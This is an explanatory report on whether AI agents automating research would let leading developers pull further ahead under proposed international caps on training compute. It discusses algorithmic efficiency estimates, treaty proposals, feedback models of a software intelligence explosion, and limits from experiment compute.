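# Whether AI-automated research would widen the leaders' advantage under a cap on training compute

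## What a training cap limits and what it leaves open

A training cap is a proposed rule, usually part of a larger international agreement, that would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. A model acquires its abilities during training, when computers process large amounts of text, images or practice tasks and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The total number of arithmetic operations in this process is the model's training compute. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

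Advocates of a cap would mostly prefer to limit what models can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states this preference. Advocates limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before its training. Computation is also practical to limit because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, which very few factories make and inspectors can count.

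The weakness of the approach is that the same amount of computation buys more ability every year, as developers find better ways to train.

### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Better network designs raise it, and so do better training data. Researchers often express an improvement as a compute multiplier: a method with a multiplier of 2 gives the result that the old method would have given with twice the computation. Effective compute combines the two quantities:

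effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A 2026 essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, explains the idea with a graph. On the graph, a line shows capability rising with training compute. A better method shifts the line left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute.

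Suppose a cap allows 10²⁵ FLOP per model and two developers both train at the cap. If the leader's methods are three times as efficient as the follower's, the leader's effective compute, measured relative to the follower's methods, is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The follower would need to train with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the leader's model, and the cap forbids a training run that large.

Without a cap, the follower could have made up the difference with money. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs triple in about eight months. Under the cap, better methods are the only way to catch up in training. An efficiency ratio of 3 does not mean that the leader's model is three times as able, only that it would take three times the computation to match it. (One can also express the lead as a time lag: how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level.)

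### Running models and testing ideas

AI companies use chips to run finished models as well as to train them. The computation used to run a model is called inference compute, whether the model is answering a question or working for hours as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools such as a code editor. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a cluster of only a few. A company with enough GPUs to train such a model can therefore run a great many copies of it.

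Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. A researcher with a new method might train two small models, one with the method and one without, and compare them. Researchers run many such trials before any final training run.

These uses play different parts in automated research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats them separately. In its economic model, inference compute and how efficiently it is used determine the supply of automated research labour. The model leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

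A developer can have a large model write training material for a smaller one, and the usual accounting counts only the smaller model's own training. Under a cap with that accounting, a developer could use unlimited inference compute to improve its training data, and none of that compute would count toward the cap.

### The caps on offer

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them specify a ceiling on training compute, and the highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues propose 10²⁴ FLOP, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) both allow 10²⁷.

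| Proposal | Ceiling on training (FLOP) | Rule for post-training | Ceiling on running speed (FLOP per second) | Training level where oversight starts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Separate ceiling of 10²³ | None | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | Licence for changes that raise capability | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ |
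| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Counts toward the total | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ |

The 10²⁵ entry is less strict than it appears alongside the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, although their larger aim is to stop training runs above some critical level.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Their cap would have ruled out new models of that size. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training compute would take a little over four years to rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

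Post-training is any further training after a model's first, general round, for instance on practice problems with checkable answers. If a cap left it out, a developer could keep improving a model that predates the agreement. Scher and colleagues therefore treat all new training on older models as post-training, with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Aguirre adds the computation used for fine-tuning and for preparing its data to the model's total. That total also includes the computation used to train any larger model that supplied training material, which would otherwise go uncounted.

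The proposals differ most on inference. Scher and colleagues would put large groups of chips under inspection but let them keep running existing models, with no limit on the amount. The two 10²⁷ proposals set speed limits. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Aguirre's ceiling corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at full speed and Miotti's to about 10,000. But Aguirre's limit applies to each AI system, and a company might run several. His definitions trace the computations that fed into a given output, back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. Under that wording, thousands of agents building directly on one another's results could count as one system, but might count as many if they reported to human researchers instead.

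None of the four proposals limits a company's total experiment compute. A thousand test runs of 10²² FLOP add up to 10²⁵ FLOP, yet each run is far below every ceiling in the table. However, Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run includes large searches over training settings, and runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval. Aguirre exempts trial models that a developer discards "on the basis of human judgment". That wording suits present practice, but it is unclear whether the exemption would apply if an AI agent decided which models to discard.

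### How fast methods improve

In the best-known estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient, published in 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Later estimates are higher, and Barnett gives the range in the literature as 3 to 60 times a year.

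The top of that range deserves less weight than the bottom. In the Epoch AI essay's table of the main estimates, the highest central estimate of progress is about 20-fold a year, and figures near 60-fold appear only toward the upper ends of the uncertainty ranges. The essay author's best guess, for all training including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Tadepalli pools four estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year. He relies mainly on the falling cost of running a model at fixed performance, which is related to training efficiency but different from it.

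How long a cap would hold down AI abilities depends on how fast training efficiency improves. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP needs a thousandfold gain in efficiency to match what today's methods would achieve with 10²⁷ FLOP. That would take a little over six years if efficiency grew 3 times a year, three years if it grew 10 times a year, and about 20 months if it grew 60 times a year.

Several of the proposals would let officials lower the cap as methods improve. That would slow the rise in AI abilities, but it would not necessarily narrow a lead. If officials cut the cap in the earlier example from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴, the leader would still get three times as much effective compute as the follower, provided that the leader's methods improve efficiency as much in small runs as in large ones.

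### Why the estimates disagree

An estimate requires each model's training compute, capability and release date. These data are scarce because companies often keep the compute secret and tests of capability become too easy within a few years. Researchers then have to draw trends through a handful of models. In an extreme case from the Epoch AI essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Projected over a year, that one comparison implies progress by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

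The choice of method matters almost as much. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on a common scale and estimated progress in several ways. Their main statistical model gives a 6-fold gain per year, and an alternative fit gives 20-fold. Direct comparisons between pairs of models range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median near 10-fold, but the researchers call this method quite unreliable.

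Statistical models in the line of work that includes the Rosetta Stone paper often assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. The Epoch AI essay, whose author made this assumption in an earlier paper, now calls it clearly false and reports researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower. An estimate based on this assumption can describe the field's average pace, but it cannot show whether one company is pulling away from another.

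Estimates also mix different sources of improvement. Much of the gain may come from better data, including text written by larger models. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. A study that leaves out the teacher's training compute will show a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though the small model could not have been made without the large one. Post-training creates the opposite problem. It has become central to leading models, but companies publish so little about its cost that no estimate captures it fully.

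The most important disagreement for a training cap concerns scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in very small runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest comes from balancing model size and the quantity of training data better.

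On this account, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries was two old ones becoming more valuable as training runs got bigger. A cap would stop that growth. Tadepalli calculates from the same study that improvements whose value does not depend on scale raised efficiency only about 2.6 times from 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year. If those were the only gains available under a cap, efficiency would rise slowly, and a leader would have little to pull ahead with.

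Scale probably does not explain all of the past progress. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figures for 10²³ extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. They also leave out post-training and take the effect of better data from earlier literature. The Epoch AI essay notes that capabilities kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP also still permits very large runs, where a new invention as good as the transformer would bring large gains to whoever had it. The historical rates are therefore a poor forecast of progress under a cap, and are more likely too high than too low unless automated research changes the pace.

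### The argument for a growing lead

The case that a training cap would widen the leaders' advantage rests on four premises.

1. **The cap leaves inference and efficiency research open.** Developers may keep running their best existing models and may put them to work on better training methods. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in this way "through inference alone". How far the premise holds depends on the agreement: speed limits would restrain such work, and Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict the research itself.

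2. **Leaders can turn inference into more research than followers can.** They start with better models, and they may also have more chips to run them on. The premise weakens if followers can rent equally good research agents, or if the agents contribute little that human researchers could not do as quickly.

3. **More research gives lasting faster progress.** Two things stand in the way. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain costs more effort. New ideas also need testing, and a company does not acquire more experiment compute by running more agents. If these limits bite hard, automation gives the leader a single jump in efficiency, after which its pace falls back.

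4. **Followers copy too slowly to offset the leader's gains.** A discovery that reaches the follower within weeks does little for the lead, however valuable it is. One that stays secret for years keeps its full effect.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Suppose the leader starts out three times as efficient as the follower, and its efficiency grows sixfold a year while the follower's grows threefold. The leader will be six times as efficient after one year and twelve times after two, even though both developers still train with 10²⁵ FLOP. If copying lets the follower grow sixfold as well, the ratio stays at 3 and both sets of models improve quickly. The field as a whole can therefore progress quickly while the lead stays the same or even shrinks. The sections below examine the evidence on each premise.

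## How AI models can speed the search for better training methods

If a developer's models find a better training method, the next model does better research or costs less to run, which speeds up the search for further improvements. Much of the argument that the leaders' advantage would grow depends on how strong this feedback is.

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the most that the cap allows. The feedback then works as follows.

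1. The developer runs many copies of the model as research agents. They study earlier results, propose changes to the training method and write the code to test them.
2. The agents test the changes by training small models, which uses experiment compute. Most changes fail, but a few work, and together they give a compute multiplier of, say, 4.
3. The developer trains a new model. It can use the full 10²⁵ FLOP again and get a more capable model. Or it can match the old model with a quarter of the computation, typically by making the new one smaller, so that each copy is cheaper to run.
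4. The developer puts the new model to work on the same chips as before. Either each agent does better research or more agents fit on the chips, so the search for the next multiplier starts with more research labour than the last one had.

This feedback loop needs no new chips and no training run above the cap. Parts of it already exist. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies. The feedback should be much stronger once agents can do all of the work, because until then human researchers must do whatever the agents cannot.

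### From chips to research labour

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an economic analysis, uses a simple formula to convert inference compute into research labour. It assumes an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher and needs a fixed amount of compute to run. The number of AI researchers is the developer's inference compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, divided by that fixed amount. Doubling either the inference compute or the efficiency therefore doubles the number of AI researchers.

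Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expect the figure to reach many millions within a few years, because the compute needed to run a model grows more slowly than the compute needed to train it. Developers usually spend extra training compute by enlarging the model and its training data in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in training compute produces a model ten times as large, which takes about ten times as much compute to run. A cap would stop this growth in model size, but a developer that kept buying chips could still run more copies every year.

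One copy of a model may do less work than one researcher. The first agents able to do all of a researcher's work might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Eth and Davidson point out that ten million such agents would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expect the thinking time needed to fall quickly as methods improve.

Spending on present agents also brings diminishing returns. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI abilities, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR also estimated that people become better value than agents above a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. The agent runs were preliminary and date from July 2026, but they show why doubling spending on inference need not produce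 twice as much research.

Even very capable agents would get in one another's way. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an online essay, compares two imaginary companies with the same total compute. The ordinary company has 4,000 researchers and engineers who work for a year. The automated one has 200,000, all as good as the world's best, who do 50 years of work in that time. In this scenario, the automated company uses a fifth of its compute to run these researchers, at about 10 H100 chips each.

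The automated company has better staff and 2,500 times as many years of work, yet the essay's best guess is that it would progress only about 20 times as fast, partly because of duplicated effort. The essay in effect treats 50 times as many staff as worth only about three times as much, but it discounts extra speed much less. If that is right, a developer gains more from making its agents faster than from running more of them. The guess of 20 is based on intuition, not measurement, and critics of the essay think a shortage of large experiments would slow the automated company further.

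### A simple model of the feedback

The model below illustrates when the feedback speeds progress up and when it dies away, but it is not a forecast. A is algorithmic efficiency, I is inference compute used for research, E is experiment compute and L is research labour.

L = I × A^s

growth rate of A = constant × L^a × E^b × A^(−β)

The first line describes how better methods raise the amount of research the same chips can do. If s is 1, doubling efficiency doubles research labour. In the second line, a and b are the weights on labour and experiments, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. A developer that has already made many improvements has a high A, so its efficiency grows more slowly for the same effort.

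Economists have long used equations of this kind to study research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a version in which experiment compute is the only input. Under that assumption, adding research labour makes no difference, and progress always slows if experiment compute stays fixed. Automation can therefore speed up progress only in a version that gives labour some weight.

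Substituting the first line into the second gives

growth rate of A = constant × I^a × E^b × A^(a·s − β)

With I and E fixed, only the last term changes. If a·s is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If β is greater, improvements continue at a falling rate.

When a = 0.55 and s = 1, a β of 0.4 makes the exponent on A 0.15, so each tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.15, or 1.41. If β is 0.7, the exponent is −0.15 and each tenfold gain multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. If the first tenfold gain takes a year, then with β at 0.4 the second takes about eight and a half months and the third about six. With β at 0.7, the second takes about 17 months and the third about two years.

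These cases assume a fixed stock of chips, but a cap on training compute would not prevent a developer from adding more. With b = 0.45, a developer in the slowing case could restore its original growth rate by adding 41% more chips for both inference and experiments. A wealthy leader could therefore keep up its pace under a cap even if the feedback would fade without more chips.

Nobody has measured the weights directly. We can guess at b, the weight on compute, by estimating how much researchers would slow down with less compute, once they had adapted to the shortage. If a tenth of the compute would make them 2.5 times slower, b is 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. If labour and compute mattered equally, b would be 0.5. The value of 0.45 lies between these. If doubling both inputs doubles the pace, the weight on labour is then 0.55.

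The value of s is also uncertain. If all progress came from making models smaller, s would be only 0.5, and the feedback would fade even with β at 0.4. This is because a model half the size takes half as much compute to run but a quarter as much to train, since it also needs half as much data. But some improvements reduce only the compute needed to run a model, and Eth and Davidson expect training and running efficiency to improve at similar rates. They cite OpenAI figures for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. More capable agents could push s above 1 if one very good researcher is worth more than several weaker ones.

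The same condition affects the gap between two developers. Suppose they have equal chips and the leader is three times as efficient. With β at 0.4, the leader's efficiency grows about 1.18 times as fast as the follower's, so the efficiency ratio rises. With β at 0.7, it grows only 0.85 times as fast, and the follower would gain ground without copying anything because the easier discoveries would still be ahead of it.

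### Forethought's analysis

In the best-known study of this feedback, published by the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson examine whether progress would accelerate with a constant amount of hardware if AI systems could do all AI research. They call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion, where "software" covers training methods, data and the tools around a model.

Eth and Davidson explain the condition with a small example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair needs three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair finishes in a month and a half, so progress is speeding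 up. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

The report summarises this with r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. In the simple model, r corresponds to a·s/β, which is about 1.4 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the slowing one. Eth and Davidson count an increase in ability as a doubling of software if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would.

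To show how much r matters, they suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. If r is 3, the fifth doubling takes about five days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. So even when each doubling takes longer than the last, a developer that automated its research a year before a rival could gain a large lead, because it could make most of those improvements before the rival began.

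For evidence on r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast efficiency improved in several fields with how fast research effort grew. Most of the estimates come from earlier work at Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Uses the number of people publishing papers as the measure of effort |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs work differently from today's AI models |
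| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not in computation |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | These rarely use neural networks |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 | This rarely uses neural networks |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Infers research effort from US programming jobs and degrees |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant because image recognition relies on the same basic technology as language models. Eth and Davidson then adjust upwards because the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which might double r, and gains in ability that efficiency figures don't measure, which might double it again. Their best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4.

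But all of these fields had growing supplies of computing power, so Eth and Davidson cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under those conditions at 30% to 60%, though they say they hesitate to give a number at all.

### What the estimates of returns leave out

The cut from a range of 1 to 4 down to 0.5 to 2 is a judgement, and much depends on it. The usual method compares progress with growth in the number of researchers. If much of the progress came from extra chips, this method overstates the researchers' contribution, and automating their work would achieve less than the estimates suggest. A follow-up post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calls the shortage of compute the best objection to the idea, but argues that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research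 than in the wider economy.

In the simple model, the error could be large enough to make slowing progress look like accelerating progress. Suppose that in recent years research staff grew 1.6-fold a year, compute fourfold and efficiency 3.5-fold, which are plausible round figures. Crediting all the progress to staff gives an r of about 2.7, well into the accelerating range. With weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, however, about 70% of the growth in research inputs came from compute. With fixed hardware, r is then about 0.8, and progress slows.

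The result also depends on how fast efficiency has really been improving. Growth in research inputs has to offset the rising difficulty of new ideas, so faster past progress implies that ideas have been getting harder to find more slowly. With the same growth in staff and compute, the model gives:

| Past growth in efficiency | Implied β | Effect of a tenfold efficiency gain on the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
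| 9-fold a year | 0.40 | Multiplies it by 1.41 |
| 3.5-fold a year | 0.70 | Multiplies it by 0.71 |
| 1.9-fold a year | 1.38 | Multiplies it by 0.15 |

The first two rows repeat the two cases worked out earlier. The first is close to the best guess in Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, about tenfold growth a year, and the second is close to the older estimate of roughly threefold. The essay argues that some studies of the feedback rely on the older figure and so underestimate the chance of an explosion. Replacing threefold growth with tenfold roughly doubles any estimate of r.

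The dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found works in the other direction, and it matters especially under a training cap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies their findings to a fixed scale. On the paper's figures, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, efficiency would have improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, which is the 1.9-fold annual growth in the last row of the table.

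The last row would imply very weak feedback under a cap, but its figure probably understates what a developer could achieve. The proposed caps are at least a million times higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and better data and post-training would bring further gains. Forethought thinks it rather likely that the gains from post-training also depend on scale, partly because training by trial and error works only if a model already succeeds some of the time, and small models may succeed too rarely to learn. No study has measured how much these gains grow with scale.

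Scale also affects how well past rates of progress predict future ones. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers may have picked the easy improvements at each new level of computing power, then moved on to a level nobody had explored. A cap would keep everyone at one level, where the easy improvements would run out. But Forethought argues that if each level has its own stock of possible discoveries, the stock at today's level may be larger than earlier ones were. Together, these effects could raise or lower the chance of an explosion, but the note concludes that a hard cap would probably restrain progress more than earlier estimates implied.

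Better data could settle some of this. In an exchange with the forum user "deep", the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt complained that Epoch AI's study of returns does not directly target language models. He wanted Epoch to collect figures from AI companies on algorithmic improvements, staff numbers and experiment compute. Without such figures, all estimates of r for language models rely on evidence from other fields or on guesses about how much the companies' chips contributed.

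### The time needed to train each new model

Research agents improve only when a better model replaces them, and a frontier training run can occupy a large data centre for several months. If each generation could improve only modestly on the last, waiting for these runs would slow the feedback even if r were well above 1.

Eth and Davidson think that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut the next run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain to improve the model. If the first run took two months and each later run took three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took nine-tenths as long, they would fit into 20 months. Davidson's modelling suggests that, with retraining, getting from the first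 fully automated research to far more capable AI would take between one and three times as long as it otherwise would.

Developers cannot use any part of an efficiency gain both to shorten training runs and to train better models. They might avoid some of the wait for new training runs by improving the tools around a model, or by adding short rounds of post-training to an existing one. Under a cap, the post-training option depends on whether the rules count post-training compute.

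A cap changes this calculation in favour of developers with many chips. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10²⁵ FLOP in little more than a day. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of full speed, so the run would take about three days if the developer could spread it over that many chips. Under a 10²⁵ cap, the final training run would therefore hardly delay a large developer. Under a 10²⁷ cap, it would take the same chips about 290 days, and a developer with more chips would have a real advantage because it could replace its agents more often.

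### Why automation makes compute matter more

When people do the research, a developer's chips limit its experiments, but the size of its staff depends on salaries and hiring. Once AI agents do the research, they also run on the developer's chips, so a developer with fewer chips has fewer researchers and can run fewer experiments.

As a first estimate, the simple model with b at 0.45 gives a slowdown of about 2.1 times for a human research team whose compute is cut fivefold. Under full automation, the cut would reduce I as well as E, and progress would slow by a factor of five. That figure is too high, because agents working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and the remaining agents would be as fast and capable as before. If a group's useful labour grows only with the square root of its size, the slowdown is about 3.2 times. It could be somewhat larger if a chip shortage also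 forced the developer to run slower agents.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that progress would slow by a factor of about 2 with human researchers and 3.5 with full automation. These round figures are guesses, since no company has run the experiment. If the rate of progress is modeled as a power of compute, the exponents are about 0.43 and 0.78. A developer with ten times the compute of a rival would progress about 2.7 times as fast with human researchers and about 6 times as fast with automated ones.

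Two data centres illustrate what such exponents could mean. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They estimated the site's power from its rooftop cooling equipment, and from that the number of Huawei chips it could hold. Their estimate is equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as the Huawei site.

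Suppose two developers had equally good methods and staff, and each had one of these sites for its research. The developer at Colossus 2 would progress about 3 times as fast as the other with human researchers, and about 8 times as fast with fully automated research. Uncertainty about Horinger alone widens these figures to 2.4 to 4.4 times with human researchers and 5 to 15 times with automated ones. The calculation also extrapolates from guesses about a fivefold difference to a much larger one.

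A training cap would remove only part of this advantage. Under a 10²⁵ cap, either site could finish the largest permitted run within a few days. Under a 10²⁷ cap, that run would take about 10 days at Colossus 2 and about 20 weeks at Horinger, even with every chip at full speed. Under either cap, the larger site could run many more agents and experiments between training runs.

The comparison is between two sites, not two countries. Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese data centres that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they estimate that by August 2026 Horinger had used only 11% of the supply of its main chip. The site is still growing, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data page on it, projects the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. The gap between chip companies is larger than fourteenfold. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate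 that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. But Nvidia's customers include many competing developers, and Horinger probably serves many users too. The speed of automated research depends on how much compute each developer can give to its own agents and experiments, and that cannot be worked out from the totals for a site or a chip company.

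## Whether limited compute for experiments stops the feedback

Research agents can propose thousands of changes to a training method, but testing them takes chips. Sceptics of the feedback loop argue that a developer with a fixed stock of chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Adding agents, however able, would then achieve little, and the leader would need more chips to keep pulling ahead.

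Whether the sceptics are right depends on how far extra research labour can make up for missing experiments, and on how large the experiments have to be.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one largely makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it does not. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use σ% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The simple model in the previous section assumes that σ is 1.

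Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 test runs a month. It adds AI agents that do the work of another 900 researchers, but gets no more chips. If σ is zero, the agents add nothing, because all the test runs are already in use. If σ is higher, the lab can get more out of the same 1,000 runs, for instance by choosing ideas more carefully or stopping unpromising runs early.

The standard formula for this, with equal weight on both inputs, is

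pace = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E and L are experiment compute and research labour relative to their starting levels, so in the example E stays at 1 and L rises to 10. (When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of E × L.)

| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
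| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | About 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

Whenever σ is below 1, adding labour can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. Because ideas get harder to find, a lab near the ceiling would gradually slow down. But the first tenfold increase in labour helps by a fairly similar amount for any σ between 0.7 and 1. The large differences between these values come later, so the early effects of automation would be of little help in predicting its eventual effects.

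### Evidence from company spending

The only direct attempt to estimate σ for AI research is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the source of the formula for converting chips into researchers. The paper uses 27 observations covering staff, wages, chip rental prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, yet its share of companies' spending grew. If labour and compute were complements, that share would have shrunk, because companies would still have needed both. This suggests they are substitutes, and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is 2.58.

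Their second estimate uses the same data but measures research compute differently. It counts how many experiments near the size of a company's largest models could be run with its research compute. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if they could not do without them. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

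The two estimates therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Which one applies depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, progress in Whitfill and Wu's model can become explosive only if human researchers could have made it so without AI, a condition they find fairly implausible.

The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the data cannot show what companies do when they can run more of them. The ratio is also in doubt, although a constant error in it would do little harm. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite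 an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu wrote that later paper with seven others, and it calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

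Even if σ is 1, the weight on compute matters, as the simple model showed. A calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI essay, puts that weight at about two-thirds. This cuts the estimated return to research roughly threefold, which puts it below the level needed for progress to speed up.

### Replies to the objection

Sceptics have sometimes taken a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson rejects the comparison in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Such studies measure the effect of adding workers, not the effect of making them cleverer or faster at thinking. Factories also have no equivalent of testing an idea on a smaller model, as AI researchers can. He thinks that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could surely speed up AI progress more than tenfold on today's chips, so he puts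 σ between about 0.83 and 1. On that view, limited experiment compute would hardly slow the early stages of the feedback but could well stop it after a few tenfold gains.

Davidson also argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. If methods become twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. This helps only if those models are still large enough to be informative. Davidson responds to this concern that, for ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world's chips could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet efficiency kept improving.

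Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, accepts this as a fair point but notes that what counts as a "small" experiment has grown. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with a frontier training run, but it would have been enormous a few years ago. Past progress may have needed experiments that grew in absolute size, even if they shrank relative to the largest models.

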